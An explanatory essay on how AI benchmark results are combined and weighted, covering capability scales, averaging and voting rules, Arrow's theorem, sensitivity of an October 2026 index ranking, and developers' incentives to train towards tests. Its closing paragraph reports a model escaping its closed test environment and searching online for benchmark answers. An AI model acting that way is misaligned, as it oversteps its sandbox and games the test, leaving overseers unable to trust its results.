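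Benchmarks still differ in their influence, which depends partly on the model being measured. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result carries roughly seven times as much information about a model whose capability is 145.4, because the information depends on the square of the slope. For a model at 165, the WeirdML result carries more information, because the model should already score about 98% on ARC-AGI and further capability would barely raise that score.

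Even with a fitted scale, people still have to choose which benchmarks to include and decide whether one number is enough. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) say that a single number can't really capture what a model can do, but they use one for simplicity. They fitted an earlier version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It predicted the scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than GPQA Diamond alone did, with an R² of 0.85 compared with 0.75.

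The failed predictions show that a single score can miss a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A software company that relied on the general scale would therefore have underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. Epoch AI also publishes separate scales for software engineering and mathematics, which should help such a company.

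The method also gives a range of uncertainty for each model. In mid-2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161 (range 158 to 169) and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 156 (range 153 to 164). The ranges overlap, so the order of the two models is less certain than it looks from the scores alone.

### Two kinds of average

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. If one system scores 90 and 10 on two tasks and another scores 45 on both, the first has the higher *arithmetic mean* (the sum of the scores divided by two), at 50 compared with 45. But it has the lower *geometric mean* (the square root of the scores' product), at 30 compared with 45.

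The arithmetic mean lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. That makes sense if the tasks are separate and equally common. Out of 100 requests, half of each kind, a system with a mean accuracy of 50% would handle 50 correctly, and one with a mean accuracy of 45% would handle 45.

The geometric mean suits work where each job requires both tasks, such as finding the right documents and then summarizing them correctly. If failures on the two steps are independent, the first system finishes 9% of jobs (0.9 × 0.1), while the second finishes about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as this product. It also gives zero to any system that scores zero on one task, which is right if the task is essential but too harsh if users can easily do without it.

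*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared the two means on the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards. On each leaderboard, the same seven systems ranked highest under both means. The complete rankings agreed much less, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.45, where 1 is an identical order. On these leaderboards, then, the choice of mean mattered little for identifying strong systems but more for putting systems in an exact order.

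### Tasks as voters

Both means assume that scores on different tasks are comparable. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by using only the order of the systems on each task. Each task then works like a voter who ranks the candidates, and the evaluator needs a voting rule to combine the rankings.

Rofin and colleagues propose eight rules. Under the *plurality* rule, the system that comes first on the most tasks wins. The *Borda* rule gives a system one point for every system it beats on each task. The *Condorcet* rule compares systems two at a time, and a system wins if it beats each of the others on a majority of tasks.

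On GLUE, every rule in the comparison produced the same winner as the arithmetic mean, but on SuperGLUE three of the five voting rules produced a different one. People, whose results the leaderboards include for comparison, rose by up to 13 places on GLUE under some rules. Two rules ranked people second because they had the best score on several tasks. So whether AI seemed far ahead of people on GLUE depended partly on the voting rule.

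Sometimes majority voting doesn't produce a ranking at all. Here are three systems with the same average:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Whichever system the evaluator puts first, another beats it on two of the three tasks. The Borda rule gives each system three points. Any rule that treats the tasks alike and the systems alike must also tie them, because each has one first, one second and one third place.

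Unequal weights break the tie. With 50% of the weight on task 1 and 25% on each of the others, A scores 75, B 70 and C 65. B would win if task 2 had half the weight, and C would win if task 3 did, but the scores give no basis for deciding which task should get the extra weight.

Such cycles also occur in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) took HELM's results on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Searching different sets of three measures, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

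### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. For benchmarks, the theorem says that if there are at least three systems and at least two tasks, no rule for turning the tasks' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, with no cycles.
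- If every task ranks one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two systems depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding a third system can't change it.
- No single task always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the second condition. The Borda rule avoids cycles but fails the fourth condition, as does ranking systems by their average win rate. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks and three models, two of which tie for first place with ten wins each. When a fourth model is added, one of the tied models beats it on six tasks and the other beats it on all nine, so the latter now leads by 19 wins to 16, although neither has changed.

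Adding a model to a ranking can change the order of two others, even near the top of a real leaderboard. On HELM's world history questions, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third, two places ahead of GPT-3.5. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5's position there.

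Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A weighted average of fixed scores always gives a consistent ranking, and adding another model doesn't change the order of the others. The average avoids Arrow's problem by also using the size of the gaps between scores, so someone has to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another. The theorem is therefore a reason not to expect voting rules to remove the need for judgement, but it doesn't show that every combined score is meaningless.

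### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt also studied how easily rankings change in practice. They measured a benchmark's *diversity*, meaning how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. For seven benchmarks that average task scores, they then measured *sensitivity* by replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones and searching for the mix of correct and random answers that changed the overall ranking most.

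| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models in reverse order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96, so the benchmarks with the most varied tasks had the least stable rankings. For eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate, Zhang and Hardt instead added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top fifth changed. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, but on more than half of these benchmarks a model moved at least halfway through that top group.

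These are worst cases. Adding random answers to a task brings all models' scores closer together without changing their order, which affects the average in the same way as lowering the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt's search could lower a weight to 1% of its original value or less, which almost removes the task. They call such changes irrelevant because the order on each task stays the same, but an average is supposed to reflect the size of the gaps between models. It would be strange if removing most of a varied benchmark's tasks had no effect on its ranking. The result is still a useful warning that a broader benchmark needs better reasons for its weights, because its ranking depends more on them.

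### When a consistent ranking exists

Gordienko and colleagues reply to this pessimism by questioning Arrow's first condition. A rule for combining benchmark results doesn't have to work for every conceivable set of rankings, because real measures follow patterns. Larger models, for example, tend to be more accurate but slower. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking, and meets Arrow's other conditions, if the rankings have any one of three patterns:

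- **Single-peaked:** The models can stand in a line so that each measure has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- **Group-separable:** Any set of three or more models contains a smaller group that each measure places either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Nearly unanimous:** Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

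The first two guarantees also require an odd number of measures. Questions about human ageing give an example of a single-peaked pattern. The newer of two GPT-4 versions is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and the older GPT-4 does best on length. With the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line, every measure fits the pattern. The older GPT-4 wins because it beats each of the others on two of the three measures. But the voting rule weights length and accuracy equally, so a user who cares mainly about accuracy should still choose the newer version.

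In 46.5% of 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM, at least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects. Majority voting doesn't need these patterns to produce a consistent ranking. It produced one in 93.65% of the individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But many of the combinations included several accuracy measures that differ only in details such as how they treat extra text in an answer. Majority voting always produced a consistent ranking when all three measures were of accuracy, but did so in only 80.84% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. This fits Zhang and Hardt's finding, since results are easiest to combine when the measures add little to one another.

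The patterns were much rarer in a second collection, OpenML, where only four of 80 datasets had one. Forty datasets gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, but the models below it formed a cycle. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. This gave a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. Users can then choose from the shortlist based on their own priorities, such as accuracy.

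## Testing how far the result depends on the choice

Nobody can prove that one set of weights is right, but an evaluator can make different choices and see whether the ranking changes. Nguyen distinguishes between getting similar numbers from a repeated experiment and *inferential reproducibility*, which means reaching similar conclusions when the set-up changes. A benchmark can easily give similar numbers each time it is run but a different ranking when the set-up changes.

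A check of the second kind could go like this:

1. Leave out each benchmark in turn, and scale the remaining weights back up to 100%.
2. Vary the weights within a range that somebody who will use the result could defend.
3. Resample the items. Draw the same number at random from each benchmark, allowing repeats, recalculate the ranking, and do this a few thousand times.
4. Change the formula, for example by counting how many benchmarks each system wins.
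5. Report each system's best and worst rank, and the conclusions that held throughout.

Most of this needs only a spreadsheet. Resampling also needs each system's result on every item.

### Claude Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra

The top of the Intelligence Index in October 2026 makes a good example because it was so close. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. The launch announcement gives scores for both Opus and Astra on four of the nine benchmarks:

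| Benchmark left out | Weight | Opus | Astra | Opus's lead on the index without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | 0.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | 1.9 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 72 | 2.3 |

Opus stays ahead whichever benchmark is left out. Leaving one out reverses the order only if the leader's advantage on it, multiplied by its weight, is larger than the lead on the whole index. If the lead is one point and the benchmark's weight is 10%, that advantage must be more than 10 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes close to reversing the order. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reproduces a table from the Chinese developer Moonshot in which Opus scores 66.4 on that benchmark and Astra scores 58.2. On those figures, Opus would lead by only 0.2 points without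 Terminal-Bench, and Astra would move ahead if the index dropped all its coding benchmarks.

The weights matter more. Astra is ahead on both science tests, so giving science more weight helps it. Combining the two tests in the proportions that the index uses gives Opus 59.8 for science and Astra 66.6. Working back from the totals, Opus averages 57.4 on everything else and Astra 53.8. If science has weight w and the other three categories shrink in proportion, Astra's lead is

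6.8w − 3.6(1 − w),

which is zero when w is 3.6/10.4, or about 35%.

| Weight of science | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.4 | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| 25% (as published) | 58.0 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| 35% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 56.0 |
| 50% | 58.6 | 60.2 | 57.5 |

A research laboratory could defend a weight of 50%, and an insurance office could defend zero. Over that range, Opus and Astra each rank first or second, and Sol is always third.

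The 35% is approximate because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers. Opus's true lead could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. Allowing for rounding in the science scores as well, the order could reverse at any weight between 25% and 44%. Astra's scores also come from different effort settings, high for its 72% on the physics problems and maximum for its index score. If it scored 65% on the physics problems at maximum, for example, science would need a weight of 40% to reverse the order.

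A rough calculation can replace resampling. Suppose Opus and Astra get different results on a quarter of the items in each benchmark. The sampling error in the gap between them is then about 1.5 points, even without counting AA-Briefcase, which uses a different kind of score. If the test items were redrawn, Astra would come first about a quarter of the time. Sol trails Astra by two points, which is also within the margin of error, so its third place is less secure than it appears in the table of weights.

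Opus comes out ahead if we count wins. It beats Astra on FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 if Moonshot's table is right. It also leads by 70% to 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, if we compare its October result with the one Artificial Analysis published for Astra when introducing version 4.3 of the index. That gives Opus five of the nine, a majority whatever the results on the other four.

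Opus and Astra were too close to rank without knowing what the user needs. Other comparisons depend much less on the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Opus, although Franzen reports that it beats Opus by 31% to 26% on GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents. The weight of GDP.pdf would have to rise from 5% to about 72% for Kimi to draw level overall, and very few users could justify that weight.

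Scores also change over time. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Opus at 59 instead of 58, a change as large as its October lead. Claude Fable 5.2 was then first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so it no longer mattered much which model had led in October.

### What happened when the index changed

Version 5 gave existing models new scores, so it was a large test of how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi counted as one because Moonshot had promised to release its parameters, which it did in November.) A reader could easily conclude from the wider gap that open models had fallen behind.

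Both gaps compare the same two models, so the models didn't change between the two versions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives Opus 58 on version 4.3.2, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Kimi 55. On version 5, Opus still scored 58 but Kimi scored 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12.

Part of the increase could come from the tests being harder, which can widen the gaps between models, as dropping the easy physics problems did. One sign is that the difference between a model's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Stretched by the same factors, a gap of 3 points would have become 4 to 6. This estimate is rough, since effort may simply matter more on the new tests, but it leaves at least half of the 12 points unexplained.

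The rest comes from the choice of tests:

| Change in version 5 | Opus | Kimi | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science added at 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 added at 15% | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 or more |
| Humanity's Last Exam replaced by HLE-Diamond | 61, then 68 | 52, then 37 | 2.2 |
| CritPt replaced by its revised hard subset | 32, then 61 | 25, then 45 | 0.9 |

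These four changes add up to slightly more than the nine points by which the gap grew, so the other changes must roughly cancel out. The announcement names another model as the best open-weight one on FrontierCode, with 28%, so Kimi's score there can be no higher than that.

Kimi and GPT-6 Astra also switched places, which stretching a scale can't cause. On version 4.3, Astra scored 53 and Kimi later scored 55. On version 5, Astra was 11 points ahead. A statement on 25 October that a Chinese model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the index would have stopped being true two days later.

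Neither version is the correct one. The new index gives a lot of weight to scientific work and difficult coding, where Kimi is weak, and drops some tests where it was nearly level. A company that wants to automate office workflows may find the gap on the old index more informative. Franzen also recommends choosing a model by workload, since Kimi leads Opus on some of the tests.

Artificial Analysis designed its separate Progress Index to track models over time, which gives another way to describe the gap. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that Kimi reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days. A newspaper could describe the same model as "three months behind" or "12 points behind", and the first sounds much closer.

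Smaller revisions have also changed the top of the index. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2. For version 4.3, the company replaced two benchmarks but kept the category weights the same, and the two models tied at 53.

Other rankings stayed the same after the tests changed. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, a score of 57, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. By October Kimi K3's score was 44, and the same two models were still ahead of it in the same order. The 13-point drop would look like a large decline in the model's ability to someone who didn't know about the new tests.

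Ranks are safer to compare across versions than points. Even within one version, equal gaps in points needn't mean equal differences in ability. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this argument about AI scales in general.

### The benchmark lottery

Researchers were running such tests before anyone ranked chatbots. In 2021, *The Benchmark Lottery* re-ranked about 55 models using their scores on different subsets of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three.

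Many of those models were variants of the same design with changes to technical details, so many probably had similar scores. Most of the 55 also didn't come first under any choice of four tasks. The result is strong evidence that the exact order at the top can depend on the choice of tasks, but it doesn't show that a suitable choice can make a weak model win.

Newer work on AI agents shows that rankings can also depend on which items are used within a single benchmark. In Ndzomga's study, random subsets of items reproduced the full ranking well on average, but the worst correlation with it was 0.54 on a web-browsing benchmark and −0.19 on SciCode, a scientific programming test, where the subset's ranking tended slightly toward the reverse of the full one. An evaluator who draws only one subset can't tell from its scores whether it ranks the agents poorly.

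Some rankings hardly depend on the choice of tasks. Zhang and Hardt split ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs at random into 20 "tasks" and ranked 112 image classifiers. Adding even large amounts of noise, which in effect changes the weights of the tasks, hardly affected the ranking, because all 20 tasks tested much the same skill.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) responds to the lottery by treating the choice of datasets as an optimization problem. It looks for a small set that ranks models in the same order as a larger pool does, which would save money and avoid unlucky subsets. But the small set can only be as good as the pool, so someone still has to justify what went into the pool.

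### Does one common factor make the choice unimportant?

ImageNet's stability suggests a good reason to worry less about the choice of tasks. If most benchmarks measure the same underlying ability, almost any broad selection will rank models in about the same order, and the weights given to each task will matter very little.

A lot of evidence supports a shared ability. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Similarly, Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In human test batteries, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

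In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such a factor in the data behind its Capabilities Index. It used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum uncorrelated with the first that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. The benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive and fairly similar weights, as expected if it reflects general capability.

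The second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks such as operating computers, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The remaining components were small enough to be noise.

Half is a large share for one factor, but the choice of tasks could still matter a lot. The other half is partly noise and partly real strengths and weaknesses. The share is approximate because most models lacked scores on some tests. Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

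Analysts do not always find a single factor, either. In two 2023 studies of language models, David Ilić found one general factor, while Ryan Burnell and others found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

A correlation of 0.73 also allows more disagreement than it seems to. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation will disagree about which of two randomly chosen models is better nearly a quarter of the time.

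Most of those disagreements will be between models of similar ability, which are the ones people have trouble choosing between. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when the data span several years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that, across all models, general ability and specific strengths each have a standard deviation of 10 points, so each accounts for half the variance. If the standard deviation of general ability is only 2 points among a few leading models, but their specific strengths vary as much as everyone else's, general ability accounts for 4/(4 + 100), or about 4%, of the variance in their scores.

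Real rivals probably aren't that extreme, but the October results show a similar pattern. Of Artificial Analysis's nine benchmarks, Opus led three, Astra two, and four other models one each. The common factor is a good reason to expect Opus, which scored 58, to beat Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36, on almost any sensible index, but it helps very little in deciding between Opus and Astra.

Specialized training can weaken the link between benchmarks too. According to Franzen, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67% between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scores on three other benchmarks rose much less, from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 23% to 25% on CritPt, and from 59% to 61% on SciCode. An evaluator who used Terminal-Bench as a proxy for the other three would have expected much larger gains on them.

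Epoch AI describes two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability lies behind all the scores, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Kimi's uneven progress is probably stronger evidence, but one model's upgrade isn't enough to settle the question.

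The difference matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a model that does well on existing tests should also be good at handling a Tanzanian land dispute, whereas in the contingent world it may be good at that only if a developer worked on it. We can't work out which world we are in from correlations between existing benchmarks, because those cover only tasks that somebody chose to test. Epoch AI suggests building an unusual test and checking whether it follows the common factor, but outsiders don't know what a model saw in training and so can't be sure what counts as unusual. Safety benchmarks often disagreed with one another in Desai and colleagues' study, which is another reason not to assume that one factor covers everything.

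### What to publish

A reader can judge a ranking only if the evaluator publishes the choices behind it. For the October comparison, a short statement could look like this:

| What to publish | For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Target domain | Difficult work and questions that a model can handle on a computer, mostly in English |
| Sampling frame | Nine benchmarks that the company selected, not a random sample from a list of tasks |
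| Exclusions | Physical work, and 30 physics problems that seven leading models solved every time |
| Weights | 25% for each of four categories, with the share of every benchmark |
| Reasons | Why science counts as much as coding, and why private tests make up most of the index |
| Sensitivity | Either model can rank first. The order reverses when science reaches about 35%, or 25–44% allowing for rounding |
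| Date | 27 October 2026, version 5, with the effort setting behind each score |

Artificial Analysis already publishes much of this, including the weights, the version and many of the exclusions. The sensitivity row would be the most useful addition, because a reader who sees only the scores 58 and 57 can't tell that a modest change in one weight would reverse their order.

Publishing each model's result on every question would let readers resample the results themselves. For private tests, the company could replace the questions with ID numbers and release only the scores, which would give developers very little to train on.

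## What the chosen tasks reward developers for building

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by one point on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI could close the gap by gaining seven points on FrontierCode 2.0, which has 15% of the weight, as this would add about one point to the index. Better answers in Swahili would add nothing, because the index consists mostly of English text. A published score gives developers a reason to improve some abilities before others, so the people who choose the tasks and weights influence what future systems do well.

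### Paying teachers by test scores

Economists studied the same problem in ordinary jobs long before anyone ranked AI systems. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill the tested basic skills and drop curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication, which the tests didn't cover.

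In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them poorly or not at all. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it, and some of that effort is taken from the other tasks. The more poorly the employer can measure those other tasks, the weaker the bonus should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker responds strongly to money.

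Suppose a benchmark rewards AI developers for building systems that summarize documents well, but can't measure whether a system warns the user that a document is missing. The same staff work on both abilities, and because of the benchmark, summaries improve by 4 points and warnings get worse by 2. If a point is worth the same for both abilities, users gain. If a point on warnings is worth twice as much, the gain and loss cancel out and the developers' effort was wasted. If it is worth three times as much, users would be better off without the benchmark.

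Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies besides a weaker bonus. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. The employer can also restrict competing activities instead of paying people to avoid them.

### The best weights for a benchmark

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI, with a benchmark designer as the employer and an AI laboratory as the worker. The designer announces how much each item will count, and the laboratory decides where to put its effort.

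| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The weight of each item in the published score |
| w | The value to society of a better result on each item |
| a | The laboratory's effort on each activity, such as collecting training examples |
| A | How much each activity raises the expected score on each item |
| C | The cost of effort, including how activities make one another cheaper or dearer |
| Σ | The noise in the scores, meaning how much they vary by chance and vary together |
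| r | How strongly the laboratory dislikes risk |

Here v, w and a are lists of numbers; A, C and Σ are tables of numbers; and r is a single number. A raised T swaps the rows and columns of a list or table so that the products add up correctly.

The laboratory's expected scores on the items are Aa, so its expected result on the benchmark is vᵀAa. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, which means that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The laboratory also dislikes the risk that an expensive training run will produce a disappointing score. It chooses a to maximize

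vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

At the best choice, a little more effort on any activity adds as much to the score as it costs. That gives Aᵀv = Ca, so the laboratory's response is

a = C⁻¹Aᵀv.

With this effort, the expected scores are Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. M measures *improvability*, or how much the scores respond to the weights. The effort costs ½vᵀMv. The designer can predict all this and chooses the weights that maximize the value to society minus the costs of effort and risk:

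wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

At the maximum, (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

For a single item with improvability x and noise s, the formula simplifies to v = xw/(x + rs). The table shows the best weight for two items that are equally valuable to society, with w = 1.

| | rs = 1 | rs = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily improved item (x = 4) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Hard item (x = 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

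The hard item gets less weight even though it matters just as much, because a given weight exposes the laboratory to the same risk for a smaller improvement. With no noise, both items would get their full value of 1. So a designer who wants developers to work on a hard problem should look for a more precise way to measure it. More items and repeated runs remove some of the noise, but Haupt and colleagues also count luck in training as noise, and a longer test can't remove that.

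A buyer needs different weights. A law firm comparing two systems should weight tasks by how much they matter to its own work, regardless of how easily developers could improve performance on them. One set of weights can't be ideal both for describing current systems and for influencing what developers build next.

The model assumes a single laboratory that cares only about its score. Haupt and colleagues also analyze a version in which two laboratories compete for a prize. The formula keeps the same form, but a number that depends on the contest replaces r. If the prize is large enough, that number is negative and noisy items get extra weight, because the noise weakens an incentive that was already too strong. Real laboratories also have customers, who may pay for abilities that no benchmark measures.

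### What an audit of old test questions found

Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, improvability and noise for questions in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU. For value, they used WORKBank, a survey in which 1,500 workers rated tasks in their jobs by how much they would like AI to automate them and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model then picked the five work activities, out of 24, that each test question draws on most.

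Only 6% of the questions' connection to work, measured with the automation ratings, was to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Another 27–29% was to activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement. One comparison covered 317 questions, 52 of them mathematical. For each mathematical question, some general-knowledge question did at least as well on both of the workers' ratings and better on at least one.

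This doesn't show that AI developers should stop working on mathematics. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of value leaves out consumers, students, scientists, safety and the long-run benefits of innovation. The measure includes an engineer's need for correct calculations only as part of broad activities such as processing information, and workers were less keen to have AI's help with those. A survey of physicists might well produce a different result.

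The labelling is also rough. When two people ranked the activities for 28 questions, their top fives typically shared three or four activities. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better model wouldn't necessarily fix this.

The estimates of improvability come from a series of small, 4-billion-parameter models. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve performance on half the questions. Improvement cost a median of 29 times as much on questions that responded best to *pretraining*, the initial training on a huge amount of text. Equal weights would therefore encourage a laboratory to work on abilities that fine-tuning can improve cheaply rather than ones that need better pretraining.

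But the example answers used for fine-tuning were all solutions to mathematics problems. The audit estimates that a 10% improvement on a question about teaching dogs tricks costs $385, yet mathematics problems seem unlikely to teach a model about dogs. The small model may simply have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. The noise estimates come from even smaller models, with 410 million parameters. These numbers aren't reliable enough for setting real weights, and Haupt and colleagues don't calculate a final set. The audit is more useful for showing that people can estimate all three quantities once they have said whose benefit they care about.

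### How a weight can change a model's behaviour

Developers can sometimes raise a score by changing how a model behaves, without making it more capable. AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge in the Intelligence Index, lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the index and avoiding hallucination 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answered wrongly or admitted it couldn't answer.

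Suppose a model knows half the answers and would get 20% of the rest right by guessing. Its developer can train it either to guess the rest or to say it doesn't know.

| | Always guesses | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% |
| Points with 10% on accuracy and 5% on not hallucinating | 6 | 10 |
| Points with all 15% on accuracy | 9 | 7.5 |

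When all 15 percentage points of weight are on accuracy, the developer scores better by training the model to bluff. Moving about 1.4 of those points to the hallucination rate would make bluffing and not bluffing score the same, so even a small weight on the right measure can reverse the incentive.

The same rule could also make models too cautious. A model that refuses every question gets 5 points, only one fewer than a model that answers every question and gets 60% right. A developer wouldn't build a model that refuses everything, because refusing questions it could answer correctly lowers its accuracy. But with these weights, the model in the example gains from guessing on a few questions only if more than half of the guesses are right. That threshold seems reasonable for quiz questions but too low for drug doses.

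### Training towards published tests

Developers can also train a model specifically to score well on a test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A developer can include the test's questions in the training data, so that the model answers partly from memory, or it can train the model on other examples of the same kind of task.

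Memorizing a benchmark's answers does very little to help a system with other questions. Training on the same kind of task is harder to judge, because the harm depends a lot on how well the benchmark's tasks represent the target domain. If a benchmark represents contract review well, a developer who trains on thousands of other contracts will produce a system that is better at contract review, which was the benchmark's purpose. If the benchmark contains only short contracts with one obvious flaw, the system may get better at those and hardly improve at the real job.

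Gordienko and colleagues report that researchers have documented training on benchmark data among leading models. They add that nobody can say how common it is on a given benchmark, because the developers of closed models keep their training data secret. One would expect uneven progress like Kimi's, with its big jump on Terminal-Bench, if Moonshot aimed its training at that kind of task, but also if it wanted a better coding agent for its customers.

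A developer can raise its published score without further training by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which both Gordienko and colleagues and Haupt and colleagues cite, documents the gaming of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous models' answers. Selection works because scores are noisy. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of four points, the highest score will average about six points above their true level. Publishing only that score makes the model look better than it is, even though the score is real.

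A model may also look up the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that in August the earlier Kimi K3 escaped its closed test environment and searched online for the benchmark's answers.

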